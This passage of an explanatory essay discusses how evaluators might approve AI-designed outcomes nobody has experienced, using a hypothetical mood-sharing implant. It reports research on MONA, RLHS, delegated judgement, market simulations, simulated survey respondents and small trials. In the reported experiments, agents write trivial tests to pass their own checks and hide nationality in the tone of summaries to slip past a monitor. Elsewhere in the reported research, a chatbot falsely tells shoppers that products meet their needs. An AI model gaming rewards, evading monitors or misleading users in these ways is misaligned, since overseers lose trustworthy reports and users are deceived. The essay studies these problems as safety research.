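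Byrnes takes some hope from how people seek approval. A man who is proud of his honesty might want praise from someone he admires but refuse to fake honesty to get it, because he imagines that person would despise the trick. This suggests that approval can guide a mind without making it manipulative. But Byrnes has no plan for building such a system, and one reader objected that nothing corrects imagined approval when it differs from what is good.

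### Training on one step at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) turns a similar idea into a training method called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The method is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent follows an unwanted plan whose steps earn a high reward only in combination.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can encourage such plans. In a situation *s*, it trains the agent to take the action *a* that maximises

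*r*(*s*, *a*) + expected later rewards

MONA replaces the later rewards with a judgement made by an evaluator:

*r*<sup>I</sup>(*s*, *a*) + *r*<sup>A</sup>(*s*, *a*)

Here *r*<sup>I</sup> is the immediate reward, and *r*<sup>A</sup> is the evaluator's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The optimization is myopic because later events don't affect the reward for this action. The agent can still learn long plans, but the foresight has to come from the evaluator.

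Suppose an agent writes the questionnaire that couples will later use to rate its implant. The agent earns nothing for writing it, but when the answers arrive it earns 10 points if the questions were leading and 4 if they were fair. Ordinary training therefore teaches the agent to write leading questions. Under MONA, the evaluator rates the questionnaire before anyone fills it in, so the extra 6 points from leading questions never count.

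Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three settings, using the same feedback for both. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The tests earned points for being correct, but not for covering the whole problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list already in order and wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. It earned less reward in training than the ordinary agent but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

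In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality and then decided the loan from its own summary. In the invented data, nationality always matched the "correct" decision, while income and expenses matched it only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality in its summaries. It had learned to describe English applicants' finances more negatively than Welsh applicants' identical finances. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

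The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, and each box earns a point. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push in both. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, repackaged the published code and took these final figures from the original team's data:

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Pushed in one box as intended |
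|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

These large effects show that having the agent plan less far ahead can remove an incentive to cheat without anyone having to spot the cheating. They show less about the value of the evaluator's judgement. In one loan experiment, the team accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the results hardly changed. In Camera Dropbox, the team calculated the approval from a strategy that already solved the task as intended.

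MONA also doesn't stop an agent from misleading the evaluator about the step she is judging. An agent trained with MONA would probably never find a move like AlphaGo's move 37, because no human evaluator would have seen the point of it. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for systems much more capable than those of early 2025. They advised against using it on the early 2025 systems, which they thought people could still monitor and correct.

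### Approval that depends on results

Evaluators could rate steps more accurately if they saw the results first, but this can bring the cheating back. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model and approved the summary based on whether the copy's decision succeeded. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the copy detected these cues.

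They describe six ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe. The examples show how each might work for the implant.

| How the evaluator rates a step | Example |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether it would help her finish the task herself | Would this battery test help her develop the implant? |
| Predicts whether it will help the agent, without watching what the agent does next | Would the test help an AI system develop it? |
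| Asks a better predictor | Traders bet on how useful the test will be |
| Finishes the task herself, usually in a simulation | She completes the design and tests it on simulated couples |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulation | The agent's finished design goes to simulated couples |
| Lets the agent finish in the real world | She waits to see how real couples get on |

The last of these is ordinary reinforcement learning under another name, and it is the only one that would draw on anyone's experience of shared moods. MONA therefore protects by excluding the kind of evidence that evaluators of the implant most need.

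If some couples have already tried an early version, the evaluator can still use their reports to rate a new step, provided that the new step's own results don't determine its rating. But she has no reports to use when she rates the step that would produce the first ones.

Heath set out to study how safety changes along this range, but has so far tested only approval that does not depend on results. In the most realistic version, Heath trained simple models to predict whether a move would lead to intended behaviour or cheating, and used the difference between the two predictions as approval. The best run produced no cheating, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath ran most settings only once, for 768 to 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work. An agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to cheat at it, so the absence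 of cheating is weak evidence of safety. For now, the loan experiment is the main evidence on what happens when approval depends on results.

### The outcome inside the rating

An evaluator needs some view of where a step leads, and how good that would be, to judge how much it improves future prospects. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made this objection to short-sighted training in 2020. When an agent sends an email, an evaluator who waits for the reply can see whether the email was good. An evaluator who has to rate the email immediately must predict the reply and judge how good it would be. Ngo concluded that the second evaluator does the same work with less information.

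The mathematics in *MONA* supports part of this objection. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way can find the best possible strategy if *r*<sup>A</sup> equals the reward the agent would expect after the action if it acted perfectly from then on. That condition is close to the definition of an optimal choice, so the proof assumes that the evaluator already knows the value of what follows each action.

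The evaluator's uncertainty about the implant's value carries over to the steps that lead to its general use. Earlier, she put that value at +2, with a typical error of 20. Suppose she thinks that building a prototype would raise the chance of general use by 50 percentage points. The prototype then adds +1 to future prospects, with a typical error of 10. If it costs 0.5, she approves it, but her approval is almost as uninformative as approval of the implant.

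A defender of step-by-step approval replied to Ngo that people often judge actions without working out the consequences. Most people reject killing one patient to use the organs to save five others, and few of them calculate first. Hugh could refuse to let an agent deceive volunteers or operate without consent, whatever he thinks of shared moods. The defender also argued that somebody has to predict distant effects anyway, since nobody can wait a hundred years to give feedback. It is safer for a person to do this than an agent nobody trusts, the defender said.

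Both sides have a point, because some steps depend on the outcome more than others. Interviewing people with existing brain implants and checking that surgeons can remove the device are worth doing whether shared moods turn out to be wonderful or awful. Building a factory to make a million of the implants is only worth doing if the implant is good. Approval of a single step is most reliable when the step gathers information or is easy to undo. Such steps may be enough for much of a project, but eventually someone has to approve a step like the factory, whose value depends on the outcome.

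### Ten acceptable steps

Small steps can also add up to a change that nobody would have approved as a whole. Suppose an AI system proposes one small change a year, each raising the amount of sharing by one level, starting from 0. Couples who have lived with the previous arrangement decide whether to accept each change.

A person whose favourite level is *m* rates level *x* at −(*x* − *m*)², so she dislikes both too little sharing and too much. The first evaluator's favourite is level 1. After a year at any level, people's favourite becomes the next level up. The table compares each arrangement with having no device, using the first evaluator's values and then those of the people who approve the tenth step.

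| Step | New arrangement | First evaluator | Final evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A wristband lights up when a partner is distressed | +1 | +19 |
| 2 | It lights up for any strong mood | 0 | +36 |
| 3 | An implant replaces the light with a faint feeling for an hour a day | −3 | +51 |
| 4 | The implant runs all evening | −8 | +64 |
| 5 | It runs all day | −15 | +75 |
| 6 | The partner's moods feel as strong as one's own | −24 | +84 |
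| 7 | Partners also feel mild moods, such as boredom | −35 | +91 |
| 8 | Pausing the implant alerts the partner | −48 | +96 |
| 9 | Pausing it requires the partner's consent | −63 | +99 |
| 10 | Couples give up the pause button when they marry | −80 | +100 |

The people who decide on each step rate their current level at −1 and the next one at 0, so every step is an improvement of 1 by their own values. Nobody misapplies their values or is deceived. Yet the people who decide on the first step would refuse the final arrangement.

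If she kept every decision for herself, she would stop at the wristband, because level 2 is worse than level 1 by her values. If she looked further ahead, she might refuse even the wristband. She would gain 1 point if couples stopped there and lose 80 if they went all the way to step 10. Assuming these are the only possibilities, she should refuse if the chance that they go all the way is above 1 in 81, or about 1.2%. So she could reject something harmless because of what later people might approve.

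The ten steps are *learning* if people's approval rises because they discover things that bear on the first evaluator's concerns. She may have feared that couples who felt each other's boredom would grow resentful. If couples at step 7 are in fact kinder to each other, and hearing this would have changed her mind, then people have learned that she was mistaken. The steps are *drift* if people get used to each level and their reasons would persuade only someone who had also got used to it. In the table, people's favourite level rises every year whatever they find out, so the example is pure drift.

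In real cases, learning and habit would usually both influence people's verdicts, and people might not be able to tell which had changed their minds. Evaluators could at least write down their objections before step 1 and have later evaluators answer them. At each step, they could also ask whether people approve of the entire change so far, as well as the latest part. Neither precaution would settle every case, since people at step 7 would judge by the values they had by then.

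### Choosing who judges next

Some researchers would deliberately leave judgements about the distant future to later people. The Alignment Research Center's 2021 report *Eliciting latent knowledge* is mainly about getting AI systems to report what they know, but an appendix considers how people could use such reports to guide a powerful system. It would work roughly like this:

1. A person today uses the system's honest answers to compare possible versions of tomorrow. She asks whether she has eaten and is safe, and which of the possible people in them she would trust to judge next.
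2. She picks the person she trusts most. By default this is a version of herself from the near future, but she can choose somebody wiser.
3. The system predicts whom that person would pick, then whom the next person would pick, and so on through a long chain.
4. The system chooses the action that it predicts the last person in the chain would like best.

In the report's scheme, people today judge who should judge next and also rate what happens to them over the next 24 hours, but they do not have to rate the distant future. The report explains in a footnote that everyone in the chain should help to choose between worlds as well as between judges. It presents the scheme as an illustration and does not claim that it is precise or necessarily desirable.

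Nadia, who values her emotional privacy, would only choose who decides tomorrow, without having to decide today whether a society of shared moods is good. Tomorrow's Nadia would do the same. In the meantime, the system would keep people safe and preserve their options. A reply to the announcement post, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the aim as giving people "a locally understandable environment in which to deliberate". The scheme also has people in one possible future judge a different future, so a system gains nothing by making the inhabitants of a future easy to please.

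The obvious worry is that small errors accumulate. Suppose each day's choice of judge has a 1 in 10,000 chance of introducing a serious error that nobody later corrects. After ten years, or 3,650 choices, the chance that at least one has occurred is

1 − 0.9999<sup>3,650</sup> ≈ 31%

The report accepts that the process may go wrong this way, but compares it to ordinary life, in which people also shape who they will be tomorrow and hope for the best. This reply is fair if the system only helps people do what they would have done anyway, but weaker if it searches a huge number of possible successors, because the most trusted candidate may be the most overrated one. The report also notes that a person chosen this way may be unusually likely to choose badly, and suggests delegating to a range of people instead.

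A person checking on herself after 24 hours might also miss a change in her values. In the report's example, someone watches a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant marketer and five years later devotes her life to making paperclips, though nothing looked wrong on any one day. The proposed safeguard is to compare her with versions of herself who saw other advertisements that seemed equally good beforehand. If nearly all of them think the paperclips are a bad idea, she should distrust the version who disagrees.

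This test could help distinguish drift from learning in the ten steps. If couples would reach step 10 only by following the particular sequence that the AI system chose, the sequence probably matters more than anything they learned. If they would reach it by almost any route, their approval is better supported, but they could still be wrong. In the report's example, people need a certain kind of air to think clearly and slowly go mad in most others, so most possible versions of a person would agree on something mad. Couples might likewise lose interest in privacy on every route simply because people get used to whatever they live with. The report suggests giving more weight to people in conditions close to those humans are adapted to, but for the implant this would favour people who have never tried it.

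Choosing a judge also doesn't entirely avoid the original question, because Nadia might have to choose between a version of herself who has worn the implant for a day and one who has not. This choice is probably easier than rating a whole society, because one day is unlikely to change her much and she knows herself well. The system would still have to predict what she would say after an experience that nobody has had. Under the report's proposal, the system isn't expected to make detailed predictions about distant people and would keep their options open until they can decide for themselves. Some of them would have to wear the implant to decide about it from experience.

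## Letting evaluators try an outcome before they approve it

Evaluators might learn part of what shared moods are like from a simulation, a game or a short trial, without having surgery. These methods differ greatly in how much of the missing experience they supply.

### Rating an answer after seeing its results

In ordinary RLHF, people who rate advice straight after reading it have to predict what will happen if somebody follows it, and the advice itself can make them too optimistic. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose showing raters the likely results first. Their method, *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*, works as follows:

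1. An AI system advises a user, for example about which television to buy.
2. The user, who can be real or simulated, makes a decision.
3. A *world model*, which predicts what happens next, simulates the result without seeing the conversation.
4. An evaluator sees the simulated result and then rates the advice. Developers train the system on these ratings.

The world model may be wrong, but the advice cannot influence its mistakes, so the system gains nothing by raising false hopes.

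Liang and colleagues tested this mainly in a simulated shop. A chatbot could see the price and features of three products, and customers had to ask about them. Customers scored −1 for buying a product that didn't meet their requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, they scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price they paid. When the team trained a chatbot on immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose while their scores fell below zero. It told one customer who needed 8K resolution that two products had it, when neither did. A chatbot trained with hindsight said that none of the products had it.

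A language model played the customers and supplied the ratings during training. Then 200 people used the finished chatbots and rated them twice, before and after buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
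| Average score for the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers returning the product | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally at first, although one was misleading them. This is good evidence that seeing results can make approval more reliable, at least when the results are easy to interpret. A shopper who needs 8K resolution knows that a television without it is a bad purchase. For the implant, the world model might predict that a couple will stop hiding their bad moods by the third month. The evaluator would still have to decide whether that is good, so hindsight simulation would correct her prediction errors much more than her valuation errors.

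The protection against manipulation is also weaker when an AI system designs the outcome instead of giving advice about it. Although the system's words cannot affect the world model's mistakes, its choice of design can. If the world model underestimates how tiring constant sharing is, a system that searches thousands of designs will tend to pick one with too much sharing. The optimizer's curse applies again here, this time through the world model's errors instead of the evaluator's.

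### Visiting a simulated future

In 1991, when a carmaker was considering a two-seat electric car, marketing researchers tried to give potential buyers more of the experience. *Premarket Forecasting of Really New Products* (Urban, Weinberg and Hauser, 1994) describes how buyers in Los Angeles used a computer that presented an imagined 1995. They read newspaper articles about worsening pollution, and could walk around the car in a virtual showroom, question a salesperson, read a magazine review and listen to actors playing other consumers. Then they drove a petrol car that engineers had converted to electric power.

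On average, people who saw the electric car put their chance of buying it at 53%. The researchers reduced this to 24% by comparing each person's answer with that person's answers about other cars they were considering. Some people went through the same process for a Toyota Celica, whose real sales the researchers knew, and the method overestimated those sales by 10%.

People who considered an economical petrol car in the simulated 1995 were 26% more likely to say they would buy it than people who considered the same car in the present. The simulation might have helped them understand what they would want in 1995, or it might have encouraged them to give environmentally friendly answers. The researchers could not tell which, so the company's managers attributed half the increase to each. Evaluators who visited a simulated town full of implant wearers would face the same uncertainty and would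 have no sales figures to help them resolve it.

The forecast for the electric car implied first-year sales of 3,641, according to figures that the researchers partly disguised. The company delayed the launch because the car would not have been profitable, so nobody could check the forecast.

In *Validation and Lessons from the Field*, Urban, Hauser and colleagues (1995) checked their 1992 forecast of monthly sales for a camera with a new film format. Until May 1994, the forecast was wrong by 27% on average. Much of that error arose because the company changed its prices and advertising, and correcting for those changes reduced the error to 5%. After May 1994, the original forecast was wrong by 106% on average, and the corrected one by 72%.

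The likely reason is that the magazine *Consumer Reports* had published a critical review of the new picture format. The simulation had also included a magazine review, but a much more favourable one. In a small follow-up survey, people who read the real review were about a quarter as likely to say they would visit a shop as people who read the simulated one.

The company could write a review, but it could not know what a reviewer would think after using the camera. A simulated future with the implant would be even less like real experience, because every wearer's reactions would be somebody's guess. Evaluators could not try the implant themselves either. They might try a wristband that lights up when a partner is distressed, but they would get the information without the feeling. Even a real trial can be too short. Urban and colleagues suggest that people might need a week or more with a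 radically new keyboard to judge it properly.

These forecasts were also about what people would buy. A company can correctly predict sales of a camera that buyers later regret, so even an accurate forecast would not show that couples would be glad to have the implant.

### Playing under a rule before voting on it

People can sometimes try a small version of an outcome before they approve it. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) had people play a game under a rule designed by an AI system before they voted on the rule. In each round, four players received coins and decided how many to put into a shared fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule divided it among the players.

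The choice of rule matters because players can benefit from others' contributions without contributing themselves. If the rule divides the fund equally, a player who puts in one coin gets back only 1.6 ÷ 4 = 0.4 coins. When all four players receive 10 coins and contribute everything, each ends the round with 16, but a player who keeps all 10 while the others contribute theirs ends with 22. Under this rule, contributions fell over time.

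The team trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted, and trained an AI system to design the rule that would win the most votes from these imitation players. New groups of people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, in random order, and then voted on which to use for a final set of paid rounds.

| Rival rule | How it divided the fund | Share who voted for the AI's rule |
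|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | By how many coins each player contributed | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | By what fraction of their own coins each player contributed | 54.5% |
| AI rule designed for purely self-interested players | Mostly to the poorer players when players began unequal | 57.2% |
| Trained human referees | As the referee chose | 63.3% |

The AI's rule was broadly liberal egalitarian, but it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. Koster and colleagues point out that it doesn't match any one philosophy of fairness. Voters could judge it without one because they had seen how it affected their earnings and the other players. Participants did not first vote from a description, so the study cannot show how much playing the game changed their minds.

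The game lasted 20 to 30 minutes and paid up to £8, so players had little to lose under a bad rule. The team also assigned rich and poor positions at random, and people who believe they earned their wealth might vote differently. Koster and colleagues warn that a system trained to win majority votes could neglect minorities, and suggest building protections for them into its objective.

A game could also help people judge the AI-designed constitution under which every law lapses after ten years unless a citizens' jury renews it. Volunteers could play through thirty simulated years in an afternoon and discover, for example, that juries run out of time to review the laws. But they would not learn what it is like to be 60 and unsure whether the next jury will renew the law protecting their pension.

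### Asking simulated people

The imitation players in Koster and colleagues' study were useful because they had learned from thousands of real games. Researchers have also used language models to imitate people answering surveys. If such imitation worked for outcomes nobody has experienced, a regulator could ask ten thousand simulated couples about the implant before anyone had surgery.

In *AI Forecasting*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, and the predictions were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. They remained accurate for unpublished studies that could not have been in the model's training data, so memorization alone does not explain their accuracy.

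However, the model was better at ranking effects than at estimating their size. Steve Bickley, commenting on the version of this work published in *Nature*, notes that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. Suppose a model correctly predicts that the implant would help couples more than a rival device would, but estimates the benefit at 4 points when it is really 2. If surgery and recovery do 3 points of harm, the implant would seem worth having when it isn't.

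Models do much worse at imitating particular people. A *digital twin* is a model given a large amount of information about one person so that it can answer as that person would. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes 19 studies in which each twin had a person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The twins' answers to new questions had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the real people's answers. If answers follow a bell curve, twins with that accuracy would be right about 56% of the time when predicting which of two people would like something more. A couple should not rely on their twins to decide whether the implant would suit them.

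Simulated groups can also hide disagreement. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) reports for the Pew Research Center that simulated surveys estimate American public opinion poorly, especially among Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that simulated surveys tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look almost universal.

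This could easily reverse a decision. In an earlier example, 70% of couples gained 5 points each from the implant and 30% lost 15, so the average was −1. If simulated couples made the majority's reaction look nearly universal, at 90%, the average would be

0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−15) = +3

and the regulator would approve an implant that does more harm than good.

Simulated people do worse on less familiar questions, which is the most worrying result for unprecedented outcomes. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns found that their simulation came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, a question pollsters ask constantly. On newer or less prominent questions, it was wrong by up to 12.8 points, and using more data or bigger models did not help. The polling company that published this has a commercial interest in the result,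 but the pattern is what one would expect from a model trained on past opinions.

It is also compatible with GPT-4's success on unpublished experiments, which were new but mostly measured reactions that were probably familiar. People respond to a new message about vaccination much as others have responded to similar messages before. There is no such precedent for a simulated implant wearer. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) notes that digital twins answer from statistical patterns learned in training and have no body at stake. The simulated wearer would probably combine what people have written about close marriages, jealous partners and telepathy in novels. The result might be right, but simulating ten thousand couples would mostly repeat one model's guess.

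Simulated people are more useful for planning research with real ones. If they suggested, for example, that linked couples would have trouble sleeping at different times, researchers could measure sleep from the first night of a trial.

### What a small trial is worth

Unlike all these simulations, a trial gives people the actual experience. Suppose a couple think the implant is equally likely to be worth +10 or −14 to them. A trial shows them which it is, but the surgery and recovery are worth −1 to them. They keep the implant if the trial goes well, and otherwise have it removed and return to life as it was before.

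| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Accept permanently | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−14) | −2 |
| Reversible trial | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 − 1 | 4 |
| Trial in which 30% of bad results are permanent | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.3 × (−14) − 1 | 1.9 |

The couple should refuse the implant if they have to decide permanently today, but accept a reversible trial, because a trial lets them keep the good result and avoid most of the bad one.

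This advantage shrinks if removing the implant doesn't always undo the damage. A husband who felt how bored his wife was at his father's funeral would still remember it after surgeons removed the device. If a fraction *p* of bad results is permanent, the trial is worth 4 − 7*p*. This falls to zero when *p* is 4/7, or about 57%, and if *p* is any higher, the couple should refuse the trial too.

A reversible trial also makes it less important to estimate the odds correctly. If the implant has a chance *q* of being good, accepting it permanently is worth 10*q* − 14(1 − *q*), which is positive only if *q* is above about 58%. The trial is worth 10*q* − 1, so it beats refusing when *q* is above 10% and beats accepting permanently when *q* is below about 93%. An evaluator who thinks the chance is 20% and one who thinks it is 90% should therefore both choose the trial, even though nobody has the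 evidence to tell which of them is right.

### What a trial can miss

The calculation assumes that the trial reveals the implant's true value, but some effects take years to appear. Suppose 30% of bad implants seem fine throughout the trial, so the couple keep them and suffer the full loss. This reduces the value of the trial from 4 to 1.9, as permanent damage does. If 30% of bad results are also permanent, and the two problems are independent, the couple suffer the full loss in 51% of bad cases (1 − 0.7 × 0.7), and the trial is worth only about 0.4.

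A longer trial would catch more of the delayed effects, but it would give the implant more time to change what the couple want. Nadia could probably still say after six weeks whether the implant threatens the privacy she values, but after five years she might no longer care about privacy, even though she would know far more about living with the implant. Researchers could interview wearers again some months after surgeons removed their implants, but this would help only if their original values had returned.

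Small trials miss rare harms. If the implant causes a breakdown in one couple in 1,000, there is about a 90% chance that a trial of 100 couples will include no breakdowns (0.999<sup>100</sup>). If none of the 100 has a breakdown, researchers can be reasonably confident only that the true rate is below about 3%, which would be 30,000 breakdowns among a million couples.

Some effects appear only when most people have adopted something. A trial with a hundred couples scattered across a country could show what it is like to share moods at home, but not what happens when employers expect managers to be linked to their staff. Stockholm's trial of a congestion charge was informative partly because it covered every driver entering the centre. Charging ten volunteers would not have shortened the queues. Trying the constitution in one town would have the same problem, because the town would still depend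 on national courts, taxes and police.

Volunteers may also differ from everyone else. Suppose 20% of couples long to be closer and would gain 10 points from the implant, while the other 80% would lose 4. If only the first group volunteers, the trial will show an average gain of 10 points, although giving the implant to everyone would cause an average loss of 1.2. Researchers could choose at random which volunteers get the implant first and which have to wait. This would allow a fair comparison among volunteers, but it would not measure the implant's effect on couples who would never sign up.

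People may behave differently during a trial because they know it will end. A wife who can have the implant removed in March may tolerate things in February that she would find unbearable for life. A couple in a trial also have less reason to learn to live with shared moods. The trial could therefore make the implant look better or worse than it is.

An AI system could exploit any of these gaps. If developers reward it for good results in six-month trials, that gives it an incentive to design an implant that is delightful for six months, whether or not the effect lasts. Researchers could make this harder by following participants for much longer than the system was trained to plan for, but they would have to wait longer for results.

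### Consent to a trial nobody has undergone

Volunteers in the first trial of a new drug also take something nobody has taken before. Doctors cannot tell them exactly what will happen, but most of the possible harms, such as pain or organ failure, are of a familiar kind. The first couples to try the implant would not know what some of its effects feel like, and neither would the doctors asking for their consent.

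A couple could still understand that nobody knows what living with the implant is like. They might reasonably agree to a trial out of curiosity, because they value discovering what the experience is like, or because they want to help others decide. Their consent would be more convincing if they could explain in their own words what the researchers don't know, and if they could leave the trial easily. It would be less convincing if they had relied on a glowing description written by the AI system that designed the implant.

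Leaving a trial is harder when two people share the experience. Each partner should be able to switch the device off without the other's permission, but doing so might look like admitting they have something to hide. One partner may have joined only because refusing would have looked suspicious. Researchers could interview partners separately before and during the trial, and offer a medical excuse to anyone who wanted to stop.

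Trials can also benefit society while leaving the volunteers worse off. Suppose 80% of bad results are permanent, and the implant is either good for every couple or bad for every couple. Each volunteer couple can expect 4 − 7 × 0.8 = −1.6, so they would do better to refuse. But if a regulator approves the implant only after a successful trial, each later couple can expect 0.5 × 10 = +5. With 100 volunteer couples and a million later ones, the volunteers' expected loss is 160 in total and the later couples' expected gain is 5 million. A regulator who considered only these totals would want the trial to go ahead even if the volunteers misunderstood the odds, so someone other than the regulator or the developer should be responsible for protecting the volunteers.

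Researchers can limit the number of people at risk by starting with very few. In 2006, six healthy men in London received a first dose of the experimental drug TGN1412 in quick succession, and all six became critically ill. An official inquiry recommended leaving time between volunteers in high-risk trials. Leaving time between couples would also improve consent to the implant. If one couple wore it for several months before anyone else, the next couple could talk to them before deciding, and only the first would have to decide without hearing from someone who had worn it.

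Other people may have to live with a trial they never agreed to. The couple's children would grow up with parents who feel each other's anger, and a linked surgeon's patients might not know that her husband's panic could reach her during an operation. Residents who opposed Stockholm's congestion charge had to pay it during the trial, but the cost was small and the trial short. A trial of the constitution would last decades and bind everyone who voted against it, as well as people born after it began.
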